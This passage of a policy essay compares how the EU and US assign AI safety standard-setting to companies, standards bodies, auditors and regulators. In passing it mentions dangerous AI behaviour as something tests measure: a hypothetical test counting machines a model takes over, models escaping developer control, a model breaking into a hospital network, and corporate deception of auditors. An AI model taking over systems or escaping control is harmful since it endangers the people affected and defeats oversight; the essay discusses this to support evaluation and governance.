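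Slow progress on the standards has also delayed the law. CEN and CENELEC missed their August 2025 deadline, and most duties for high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026. In June 2026 the EU postponed these duties. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date is for listed uses such as recruitment, and the later one is for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

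No older edition could stay in force in the meantime, so two private bodies could delay public duties by working slowly, whether or not anyone on their committee wanted that.

### Companies in the gap

Just Security's *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* argues that regulated companies now define what the law requires, which the standards were supposed to do. The law sets a general requirement, such as adequate accuracy or human oversight. Without a standard, each provider has to decide what is adequate and write down its reasons. If the system later harms someone, regulators and courts will consult that document because they have little else to use. The first cases may then make the provider's own definition the working meaning of the law.

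The article's example is a government agency that uses AI to screen for fraud. Nobody has published an acceptable rate of false accusations, so the agency or its supplier picks one. The Dutch tax authority had already used an algorithm to flag childcare benefit claims, and wrongly accused about 26,000 families. An outside standard for the algorithm's error rate might have forced a correction sooner, but none existed.

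According to the article, part of the difficulty is that engineers ask how a system fails and how to test it, while lawyers ask who is responsible and what rights people have. The Act requires that high-risk systems be accurate and that people can oversee them, but it doesn't settle what to do if nobody can effectively oversee the most accurate system. The article recommends that both groups draft such provisions together, rather than having one review what the other has written.

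The argument is still largely a prediction. The main high-risk duties have not started, so European courts have not yet had to judge a company's documents under them, and a judge could reject a definition that suited the company too well. The article also describes a handover from public bodies, but CEN and CENELEC are private, and companies already sit on their committees. The actual change is from companies writing standards together, with other participants and subject to a Commission veto, to each company writing its own, which is still a considerable loss of scrutiny.

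### Who takes part in JTC 21

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's members, so Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, compiled its own for *Bias baked in* (2025). Its researchers searched LinkedIn for people who said they belonged to the committee. They added people whom others had clearly described as members, and a few they found through conference profiles and similar pages.

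Of the 143 people identified, 78 (55%) represented corporations (54) or consultancies (24). Another 23 (16%) came from universities and think tanks, and 13 (9%) from civil society. More than half of the corporate representatives worked for European companies and nearly a quarter for American ones, including four each from Microsoft and IBM.

This method finds people who advertise their membership. Consultants have a commercial reason to do so, and civil servants may not, so the count could overstate the share of members from business. Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to assume such a bias. Several people familiar with the committee told it that the list seemed accurate, though it could not confirm every name.

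The list was certainly incomplete. In January 2025 the Commission put the membership at more than 200, while Hennessy and Mügge cite a figure from later that year of over 1,000 participating experts. The two figures probably count different things.

The European Commission has changed its account of the balance between industry and other experts. In its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), the Commission accepted that industry had a majority and called this "a functional feature" of highly technical standards. Thirteen months later, it told the Ombudsman that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. That figure came from a questionnaire that a JTC 21 task group sent out in March 2025. The results are on a platform that requires a login, so outsiders can't check how many members answered or whether the "independents"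 included consultants.

CEN and CENELEC sent their own reply, which the Commission attached to its letter. It dealt more with openness than with numbers. Their rules keep working documents inside the organisations, but every draft goes to public enquiry. They said they had done more than usual to inform people about the AI standards, through a website, a LinkedIn group and a newsletter with about 500 subscribers.

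A count of members may be a poor measure of influence in any case. National standards bodies cast the votes, and since 2022 EU law has allowed only their representatives to make decisions on standards the Commission requests. The Commission had complained that some multinationals held too many votes, particularly in ETSI, the telecommunications standards body. The rule makes it harder to pack a meeting as the American steel companies did in 1980, but a company with offices in several countries can still join several national bodies. An anonymous expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that at one meeting, people from seven countries made very similar points and turned out to have the same line manager.

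The national committees that publish their membership also lean towards business. Industry made up more than half of the French committee and civil society 4%. Two of the British committee's 89 members came from civil society. An officer on one national committee said that about twenty people followed the work and at most five wrote the standards. If that is typical, the identity of those few writers matters more than that of the 143 people.

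People from outside large companies hold some of the influential positions. A small-business organisation leads the working group on risk management and quality management, and the trade union confederation leads the task group on inclusiveness. The EU pays such groups to take part. Its funding averages €1.37 million a year for the consumer organisation ANEC and €366,000 for the trade unions, though this covers all their work on standards, not just AI. These groups have no vote on the final text. ANEC had experts working on EN 18286 from the beginning and welcomed the result.

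Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, found no maladministration in her decision of 25 November, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). She was satisfied that the Commission reviewed the substance of standards before approving them, but she encouraged it to press the standards bodies for more transparency. As she had pointed out in April, the EU court's ruling on public access to standards covered finished ones. It left open whether people could also see minutes and lists of participants, so the public may be able to read a standard but not find out who argued for its wording.

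### How the Commission steers the work

Hennessy and Mügge, political scientists at the University of Amsterdam, studied how the Commission controls bodies it doesn't run. They examined more than fifty documents and interviewed ten people. The interviews were all off the record, so they are hard for others to check, but the researchers compared them with documents where they could.

The Commission decides which standards to request, after much negotiation with the standards bodies. Once they have accepted a request, it has no formal power over their decisions or the content of the standard, though it can refuse to cite the finished standard. It could in theory ask the legislature to withdraw the bodies' legal recognition, but the EU would then need someone else to write the standards.

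Between those two points, the Commission relies on softer methods. It helps fund the standards bodies, and the amounts can change quickly. ETSI's funding from the Commission and a group of neighbouring countries fell from just over €3 million to just under €1.5 million between 2021 and 2023, with no public explanation. The Commission also sends officials to meetings, and in early 2026 seven were following JTC 21 as non-voting observers. Committee members told Hennessy and Mügge that officials had intervened when drafts departed from the Act, but the researchers treat this cautiously because they had few sources.

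A dispute over ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, shows what this influence can achieve. According to an expert who spoke to Corporate Europe Observatory, large American companies wanted JTC 21 to use the standard to meet the Act's requirement for quality management. The Commission judged it unsuitable, partly because it deals with risks to the organisation, while the Act is concerned with risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. JTC 21 went through the text line by line, intending to depart from it only where it did not fit. The eventual result, EN 18286, is closer to the law, but the argument delayed the start of work on it by more than a year.

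The Commission has much less influence over the international committees where many of these texts begin. In late 2024, more than a third of the standards JTC 21 was developing closely resembled ISO and IEC standards. Some ISO and IEC committees have turned down requests from European trade unions and small businesses to take part. A company can therefore help write the first version of a text before these European groups see it.

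Hennessy and Mügge conclude that the EU has strong means of control but could damage the legitimacy of European standards by using them too freely. That is a real risk if people join the committees expecting their technical arguments to decide the outcome. But the dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 was about what the law meant, and the Commission had at least as good a claim to be heard on that as the companies did.

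### The code for frontier models

The Commission's request to JTC 21 covers high-risk systems, which the Act defines mostly by their use. General-purpose models have their own rules, which add duties for models that pose "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. If a company builds a hiring tool on a frontier model, the high-risk rules apply to the tool and the general-purpose rules apply to the model.

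| | High-risk systems | General-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the details | JTC 21 | Experts chosen by the Commission's AI Office, then each company in its own safety framework |
| Effect of following them | Presumption of conformity, once the Commission cites the standard | A recognised way to demonstrate compliance |
| Public fallback | Common specifications | Common rules written by the Commission |
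| Position in early December 2026 | One cited standard, with the main duties still to start | Duties in force, and the Commission can enforce them |

The AI Office appointed independent experts to lead the drafting of a Code of Practice. They included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. The Commission received 430 submissions, and almost 1,000 organisations and individuals expressed interest in taking part. Model developers also met the chairs in workshops that other participants did not attend.

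Corporate Europe Observatory predicted in January 2025 that the developers would do the bulk of the work. Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants* quotes a later report by the Observatory and the German group LobbyControl, which said that large technology companies had "structural advantages from early on". The extra meetings support that criticism, but they do not show that the companies wrote the Code. The experts were responsible for the text, and measuring how much the access changed it would require comparing the drafts with the companies' requests.

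The Code came out in July 2025. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral were among the companies that signed it that summer. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Signing is voluntary, but every provider must meet the legal duties behind the Code. Until a harmonised standard exists, a signatory can use the Code to show that it complies, while a company that hasn't signed must show this by other adequate means.

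Those duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, a change covered in Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). Under the Act, the Commission can now demand documents from a provider and obtain access to a model to evaluate it. It can also require the provider to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model, and can fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Because the Commission can demand access, public testers in Europe no longer depend entirely on a developer's permission.

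### Process requirements and safety limits

EN 18286 gives companies procedures to follow. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as setting out requirements and guidance for defining, implementing and maintaining a quality management system. An auditor can check whether a company has such a system and uses it. But the maker of the hiring software could pass that audit and still sell a product that wrongly rejects many good applicants, because a quality management standard does not set a maximum error rate.

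Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired JTC 21, told Corporate Europe Observatory that standards bodies tend to concentrate on process, which makes outcomes harder to enforce. The Act is partly responsible for that focus here, because Article 17 requires a management system. The Act also requires the remaining risk of a high-risk system to be "acceptable", without giving a figure. The unfinished standards on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity are more likely to contain tests. When the Commission reviewed the drafts in February 2025, one of its main concerns was the level of detail in their technical requirements.

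The Code of Practice goes further on dangerous capabilities. Gardhouse and colleagues note that it requires extensive measures against misuse, a subject that gets little attention in the Act itself. The Code's safety chapter requires signatories to evaluate their models and define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached. However, each company chooses and justifies its own tiers. In the invented test with fifty machines, one developer might set its limit at five takeovers and another at fifteen, and both could comply with the Code if they justified their limits convincingly.

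Much of the rest of the Code concerns how a company organises itself. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) is about a single commitment, which requires companies to assign four kinds of responsibility for risk, give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power, and promote a healthy risk culture. These requirements are sensible, and an inspector can check at least the first two, but none of them sets a limit on how dangerous a model can be.

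So far, the EU has mainly produced requirements for process and documentation. A useful test for any AI rule, proposed in Just Security, is whether a regulator can judge a provider against something other than the provider's own choices. The Commission can now run its own evaluation of a frontier model's dangerous capabilities, but it has no common acceptance limit to compare the result with.

It can still compare the result with what the company promised. This resembles the professed standard of 1906, which the maker of a secret remedy could avoid by claiming nothing. A company that signs the Code's safety chapter has to state a limit, but it has an incentive to choose one that its next model can meet.

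## How the United States is choosing who sets AI safety standards

By early December 2026, Congress had not passed a law on frontier AI safety. California and other states had acted on their own, and the White House had collected voluntary promises from developers. According to news reports, the largest developers were planning their own standards body. Three proposals in Congress differed in who would set standards, test models and block releases.

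### California's published promises

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, passed in September 2025 and took effect the following January. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, though most of its duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish and comply with a safety framework that describes how they set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, reduce the risks and use outside assessors. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, including for materially false statements about following the framework.

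California's legislature let companies set their own thresholds, so a framework under SB 53 works much like the professed standard under the 1906 Act. Unlike the maker of a secret remedy under the older law, however, a large AI developer in California cannot avoid SB 53 by making no claims.

Suppose a developer commits in its framework to hold back any model that takes over more than five machines in the hypothetical fifty-machine test, and its new model takes over six. Releasing the model would violate SB 53. However, the developer could first raise its limit to fifteen, as long as it published the change and a justification within 30 days. The attorney general could check whether the developer had honestly described what it did, but SB 53 contains no figure that a court could use to rule that fifteen is too high.

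In 1906, a druggist who read a label declaring 7% of the active ingredient could compare that figure with the official standard of 10%. Nobody has published an official figure for the fifty-machine test or any similar test, so a reader of a safety framework cannot easily tell whether its promises are strict or weak.

Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend letting AI companies write the first draft of safety standards in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53. They argue that because AI changes so quickly, an early rule may lock in a bad policy, but waiting for better evidence leaves people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to produce that evidence. Because developers hold much of the relevant expertise, the law relies on them to design their own precautions and disclose their reasoning, and it gives public bodies the power to check their claims.

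That is a good argument for starting with company frameworks but a weaker one for staying with them, and the Carnegie paper doesn't use it to argue for staying. The paper expects later laws to go further, and it calls for California to build its capacity for evaluation and ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. California also has to decide how detailed a framework must be. If the state accepts general descriptions, several years of published frameworks might give a later standard-setter little to use. If it requires tests, results and limits, the frameworks could serve the same purpose as the data that drug manufacturers began offering the Pharmacopoeia's committee after 1906.

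The report's list of contributors also shows how small this field is. One of its writers has since joined Anthropic, one adviser has joined OpenAI, and another writer has moved to the California office that receives incident reports. A fourth contributor works for Transluce, which assesses OpenAI's models. The report discloses these affiliations, and they are no reason to dismiss it. Still, any committee on AI standards would have to recruit from much the same group, as the early USP and the American Pharmaceutical Association did in their field.

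### What an auditor would measure

SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, according to Singer and colleagues. Illinois's SB 315 adds an outside audit. How demanding an audit is depends on the standard the auditor applies. The July 2026 text of the federal FRONTIER Act, for example, provides for two kinds of review with different standards.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill on 23 July. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that the bill's contents had appeared only seven weeks earlier in a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. Trahan has since revised the bill, but the July version sets out in detail how private verification might work.

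Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a developer would have to publish a safety framework if, over three years, it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. The wording of this duty is very close to SB 53's, much as the 1906 drug clause closely followed New York's 1881 law. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for the frameworks, but each company would identify its own risk thresholds. Every year the company would hire a third party to audit its compliance with its own framework, including any limits it had set for itself. Neither could have a financial interest in the other, apart from the auditor's pay.

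Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period would face a stricter review. An independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body licensed by the government, would assess whether their framework and safeguards were adequate. The bill itself sets the standard, requiring enough protection for a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its "catastrophic risk". That term covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage, if the model contributed in certain ways, such as by helping to make a weapon or escaping its developer's control.

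The bill tells assessors to consider the probability and size of both the benefits and the risks. It gives no formula, but the natural approach is to multiply each outcome's probability by its size. Suppose a model has a 1% chance each year of causing $50 billion in damage. The expected loss is $500 million a year, so if the model is expected to bring $2 billion a year in benefits, it passes easily, even though the chance of at least one such disaster over ten years is almost 10%. If the assessor puts the yearly chance at 5%, the expected loss rises to $2.5 billion and the model fails. No existing test can distinguish a 1% chance from a 5% chance, so two careful assessors could disagree about the same model without either making a mistake.

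The verifiers would fill this gap. An applicant for a licence would submit a plan listing the benchmarks, metrics and methods it would use and explaining how it would keep them up to date. The Under Secretary could grant a licence only after finding every element of the plan adequate and the applicant independent of the AI industry. A public official would therefore approve tests written by private experts, which is roughly what the courts have asked for in cases on private lawmaking.

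But the official would approve each verifier's plan separately. The bill also calls for minimum requirements for assessments, but unless these included a common test, one verifier could pass a model that another would fail. A medical periodical complained of the same problem in 1888, when druggists acquired a second book of standards.

A verifier could lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to be unacceptably dangerous, unless it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This would give it a strong reason to be careful. The USP has never faced a comparable penalty for a bad monograph. However, the rule might also lead verifiers to report every weakness they can think of to protect themselves, which could make serious warnings easy to miss.

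The government could also revoke a licence if new technology made the verifier's methods obsolete. This would make a weak verifier easier to replace than the Horseracing Authority, which is named in its statute. The Under Secretary would have less freedom to decide which models the law covered. The July text lets the official raise the 10²⁶ threshold but not lower it, so if developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computing, the law would not cover those models until Congress changed it.

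State legislators had already proposed a similar system. California's SB 813, as first introduced in 2025, would have let the attorney general designate private certifiers based on plans the certifiers wrote themselves, and would have given certified developers some protection in lawsuits. Virginia's HB 797 is a related proposal. Another California bill, AB 1405, would require auditors to enrol with a state agency and would let people report auditor misconduct. This might improve the quality of audits but would not give auditors a safety limit to apply.

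All of these plans need competent private assessors. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on OpenAI's proposals for federal law, points out that such an industry would have to start from scratch. It suggests that government testers could be faster and more independent, since there are only about five frontier developers to assess. Officials could visit every one of them, whereas no government could have sent staff to all of the thousands of firms that made food or drugs in 1906.

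### Assessors inside the companies

Two developers have given outsiders access without waiting for a law. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six people from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access similar to that of employees. It compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

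OpenAI followed in November with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and can publish its findings independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay before publication.

These arrangements give outside testers access to unreleased models. METR's staff also have the technical knowledge that the USP's physicians lacked, but they have no vote and no power to stop a release. Their influence depends on what they publish and who acts on it.

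A narrow redaction might remove only a trade secret, or it might remove the detail another laboratory needs to repeat the test. A two-month delay could be harmless for a report on a company's procedures, but not for a warning about a model that millions of people already use.

The comparison with bank examiners also overstates METR's authority. A bank examiner works for the government and has the legal power to enter the bank, while METR is at Anthropic because Anthropic agreed to it. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Senator Adam Schiff of California called independent monitors inside the companies one of the most promising ideas he had heard, and argued that legislation should require all of the companies to accept them.

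Even with a legal right of entry, assessors would need a standard to judge their findings against. If METR reported that a model had taken over six machines, that result might be acceptable under Anthropic's framework but not under OpenAI's. Because METR works inside both companies, it may be better placed than anyone to notice such a difference, but it could publish the comparison only if its agreements allowed it.

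### The developers' planned standards authority

A common industry standard would deal with that problem. Google DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis proposed an industry standards body in July 2026. Developers at first hoped to set one up under federal oversight, but that plan stalled because a draft executive order did not win enough support within the Trump administration.

In September The Information, a technology news site, reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic intended to go ahead with an AI safety body without government oversight. They had tentatively named it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. A working group had considered several well-known people for chief executive. *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan AI safety body, The Information reports* (Stan, 2026) adds from later coverage that the body would set standards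 for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors.

These details need some caution because they come from people The Information did not name, and Stan's own outlet, The Next Web, had not confirmed them. The plan may also have changed since September. In early December the reported launch period had only just begun.

The reports did not say what the Authority could do to a member that ignored its standards. The companies modeled the Authority on FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, but FINRA works under the SEC, which can rewrite its rules. Without an agency overseeing it or a law behind it, the Authority would have only the powers its members gave it by contract. It would be closer to the USP in 1820, when its pharmacopeia bound only the physicians and druggists who chose to follow it.

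Developers might still feel pressure to join the Authority. If insurers or large customers began to insist on a certified auditor, a developer could find it hard to stay outside. The Authority would both write the standards and certify the auditors who apply them, so it would also have a say in who checks its own members.

### The White House accord

The federal government's most visible step has been an accord that six companies signed with the White House on 29 September 2026: SpaceX (which owns the AI developer xAI), Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. It contained four commitments but no dates, which came in early December after the companies met the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, chaired by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton.

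*AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* (Stan, 2026) lists the new deadlines. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and should try to convene a committee of independent directors to check that it follows them. The White House published these commitments itself, so they are better sourced than the reports about the Standards Authority.

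Oddly, each company must hire its auditor a month before it needs to have the standards that the auditor would presumably check. Those standards are also internal, so six auditors could apply six different sets. The accord sets no date for finishing an audit, and a company that misses a deadline faces no penalty.

It may still achieve something. Meta refused to sign the EU's code for general-purpose models, so its promise to hire an outside auditor by a set date is a change. The public can easily check whether a company has hired one, and a missed deadline would be embarrassing. Outsiders will find it much harder to judge whether the audit was any good.

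The government has its own testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, whose job includes assessing the safety of new models. CAISI began in 2023 as the U.S. AI Safety Institute and was renamed in June 2025. News reports now call it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, describes a tiny division that has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. CAISI did release draft guidance on measuring uplift later that month, but the guidance covers testing methods and doesn't report how any particular model performed.

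CAISI's independence is also in doubt. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the White House director of science and technology policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. According to a senior Commerce official quoted in that report, the Commerce Secretary had invited the two men six months earlier to help manage the centre. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that staff had been asked to answer informally to a White House office. Both accounts rely on unnamed officials, but both describe a move towards White House supervision of CAISI staff.

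Closer White House control might help CAISI get information and cooperation from developers. It could also expose the centre's testers to pressure when a result is inconvenient for a company with allies in the administration. If CAISI published its methods and results, outsiders would have some chance of noticing such pressure.

In August, the White House withheld the text of its voluntary AI testing framework and did not disclose the metrics or say when companies would begin using it (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). In 1906, by contrast, drug manufacturers could buy a copy of the book that the government would use to judge their drugs.

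### Three proposals in Congress

In September, a coalition that included Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute wrote to the Senate's leaders, asking Congress to have the government set binding safety standards rather than leave them to AI companies. The coalition also asked for mandatory independent audits and for states to keep the power to go beyond the federal standards. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published the letter (ARI, 2026).

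Three proposals now meet these demands to different degrees. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act in November and, according to Beyer's release, a discussion draft on 2 December. Schiff announced his MONITOR Act in a release the next day. The third proposal is Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act. Targeted News Service carried both the Beyer and Schiff releases.

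*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), an article in the AI newsletter Transformer, compares the three bills. All of them would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department to establish a system of evaluations, and would give the government power to block dangerous models.

| | Who sets the standards | Who tests | Who can block a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | The government | Government evaluators working inside the companies | The Commerce Secretary |
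| MONITOR Act | The new regulator, through its licensing system | IVOs | The government, by withholding the approval that each model needs before release |
| FRONTIER Act, as revised | No binding federal safety standards | IVOs | The government, if a model is dangerous |

The SAFE AI Act gives private bodies the smallest role. Jacobs argued that "no industry gets to police itself". Government evaluators would test a model both before the company used it internally and before release. The earlier test matters because a model can do damage inside a company before any customer sees it. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, also lists civil penalties and an emergency power to stop a model that poses a serious and immediate danger.

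Beyond testing finished models, the draft would also let CAISI require companies to specify and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on the resources they put into development. CAISI could also require a certain level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. In the text they quote, companies specify the limits, so developers might still propose the first figures and CAISI decide how much to change them.

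Another part of the draft would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people, even without a safety standard. If a model broke into a hospital's network, the hospital would have a claim even if the model had passed every test. This would give developers a reason to look for hazards that no evaluator has thought of. However, a court can act only after the harm, and a large enough disaster could cost more than the company is worth.

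The SAFE AI Act has two practical problems. First, most of its measures other than the Commerce Secretary's emergency power, which would be available almost at once, would take effect only after 18 months. A committee revising the fifty-machine test every quarter would publish six editions in that time. Second, the Act would depend on CAISI, which would need many more staff to place evaluators in every frontier company. The Institute for Security and Technology made the same point about OpenAI's proposals, saying that a requirement for federal assessment would have real force only if CAISI could keep up with every frontier release.

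MONITOR would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect put the Trump administration's current approach into law. If so, the voluntary system may already constrain developers more than its name suggests, and a statute would mainly add published criteria and a way to challenge decisions. A public official would make the final decision using test results from the private verifiers.

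All three proposals would also leave stronger state rules in place, so California could keep SB 53. The discussion draft behind the first FRONTIER bill had included a three-year ban on state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Like the three proposals, federal drug law in 1906 left the states free to enforce their own rules.

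Only the SAFE AI Act has sponsors from both parties. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised FRONTIER Act, although Trahan has said they are still talking. Any bill this Congress does not pass before it ends in early January 2027 will lapse. The sponsors will probably have to start again in the new Congress, which the Democrats will control.

### Legal force without a 1906 clause

None of these arrangements gives a private body's specification the force that the USP had under the 1906 Act. The drug clause made one private text binding on every seller who used an official name, and each later edition became binding without any official's approval. A framework under SB 53 is binding, but each company writes its own. The Standards Authority might write a common text, but no law would require anyone to follow it. The SAFE AI Act would make standards binding on everyone, but the government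 would set them.

The July version of FRONTIER comes closest to the drug clause in the 1906 Act. Each verifier would assess the largest developers against its own benchmarks, once the Under Secretary had approved its plan. Unlike under the drug clause, an official would see the methods before they took effect, and several verifiers could hold licences with different methods. The revised bill keeps the verifiers but contains no binding federal safety standards.

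A private specification could still gain some legal weight even if no clause names it. SB 53 requires companies to explain how they incorporate industry-consensus best practices into their frameworks. The July FRONTIER text calls for "widely-accepted" industry approaches and directs compliance auditors to follow generally accepted methods. Neither names a standards body, but if the Standards Authority published the only test that all the largest developers used, it would be the obvious source of such practices and methods.

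If the Authority adopted the fifty-machine test with a limit of fifteen, a developer with a limit of twenty might have to explain the difference to its auditor. A developer with a limit of fifteen could say that it followed accepted practice. A court would probably treat the Authority's figure as evidence, much as some courts treated the chemists' food standards after 1906. The Secretary of Agriculture had proclaimed those standards, but the Authority's figure would not have needed any official's approval. It could also change whenever the industry's practice did, because the phrases in SB 53 and FRONTIER do not refer to a dated edition.

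## Would recognition produce accountable benchmarks or industry rules

The developers' planned standards authority could write a test that gained legal weight even though no legislator had voted for it. Several legal scholars and policy researchers would prefer governments to decide openly which tests carry legal weight and to give private bodies a defined role in law. A commentary in Fortune (2026) describes the problem they want to solve: the companies building frontier models also decide what counts as passing.

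Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent verification organisations (IVOs), sets out the alternative in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*. The government would set safety outcomes, competing licensed organisations would check whether AI systems meet them, and no organisation would build, test and set the standards for the same system. Supporters expect private specialists to know more than officials and to revise their methods faster. They also hope to give courts and customers something clearer than each company's own promises.

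### What three plans would delegate

The idea goes back to a 2019 proposal by Gillian Hadfield, now a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. The current version, *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark 2026), proposes that governments set the results they require, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and license private regulators that can achieve them. Every company in the field, which for AI would include Anthropic, would have to buy the services of one of these regulators.

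Hadfield and Clark's example for frontier AI concerns biological weapons. Each developer would need a contract with a licensed red-teaming company, which would attack the developer's model to find its weaknesses. A public licensing group of experts would ask whether the red-teaming company's methods justified "high confidence" that a model would not help terrorists produce certain toxins. The group would decide what "high confidence" meant and could add numerical measures later. The red-teaming companies would invent the attacks and compete on cost and efficiency. Hadfield and Clark think only such a market would attract the money and engineers needed for testing methods to improve as fast as the models.

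*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball 2025) proposes a voluntary scheme. Private bodies licensed by a government commission would write safety standards and evaluations, audit their member developers once a year, and certify those that complied. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over other people's misuse of their models, unless the developers had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The commission would investigate the private bodies and revoke their licences for negligence, but it would have no broad power to make rules.

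Ball's plan would make some court cases much simpler. Suppose a criminal uses a model to shut down a hospital's network and the hospital sues the developer. Today a judge and jury would have to work out what a careful developer should have done. Under Ball's plan, they would ask whether the developer was certified and, if so, whether it had behaved recklessly or worse. The rule is clear, but it would often leave the hospital to bear the loss.

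*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on how outsiders should check a company. Auditors would see confidential information, choose their own measures and examine the whole organisation, including models it uses only internally. The paper defines four levels of assurance. At the lower levels the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides, and at the highest the auditor could rule out significant deception. The paper recommends the first level for frontier AI generally and, soon, the second for the leading companies. It considers the top two not yet feasible. A private non-profit would supervise the auditors, but government would have the final say on its standards.

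| Plan | What private bodies would do | What stays public | Must developers take part? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory markets | Devise tests and requirements and apply them to their clients | The required outcomes, licensing and checks on results | Yes |
| Private governance | Write standards, certify developers and audit them | Licensing, investigation and revocation | No, but members gain protection from some lawsuits |
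| Frontier AI auditing | Choose audit methods and supervise auditors | Final approval of the supervisor's standards | The paper relies mostly on incentives, such as government purchasing rules |

None of these plans guarantees a common test. Hadfield, Clark and Ball want several private bodies to try different methods, which may well produce better ones. But one body could then pass a model that another would fail, as with the verifiers in the July FRONTIER bill.

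A government can impose a common test. Hadfield and Clark describe a Chinese technical standard, issued by a government-authorised body, that requires developers to keep at least 500 questions a model should refuse and 500 it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first group and no more than 5% of the second. An inspector can apply these thresholds easily, but they would be far too loose for requests about weapons. If a model has an independent 5% chance of answering each request it should refuse, someone who asks in twenty different ways has about a 64% chance of getting at least one answer.

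### Choosing a lenient verifier

Law professor Gabriel Weil accepts that private experts may be better than officials at judging frontier models, but he objects to developers hiring them. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) argues that a verifier that depends on developers for repeat business has a reason to be lenient, and that a developer free to choose will find the most lenient one. Before the 2008 financial crisis, companies issuing securities chose and paid the agencies that rated those securities, which led to lenient ratings. Weil thinks a liability shield makes the problem worse, because a shielded developer need only do what earns the shield and has less reason to reduce other risks.

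Supporters of private verification often cite Underwriters Laboratories (UL), which has certified electrical products for more than a century and now takes its fees from manufacturers. Weil gives a good reason to doubt that the comparison extends to AI. UL began in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers, who lost money if it was wrong. Today the people who buy an electrical product are usually the ones it could injure, so they want an honest certificate. A hospital attacked by someone else's AI model isn't the developer's customer, so it can't put the same pressure on the developer.

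Ball expected this objection and proposed a severe penalty for lax verifiers. If the commission revoked a verifier's licence, every developer it had certified would lose legal protection, including those that had done nothing wrong. Developers would therefore have a reason to avoid a verifier known to be careless. But if three of the five leading developers used the same verifier, the commission would probably hesitate to revoke its licence, because punishing a single failure would expose most of the industry to lawsuits.

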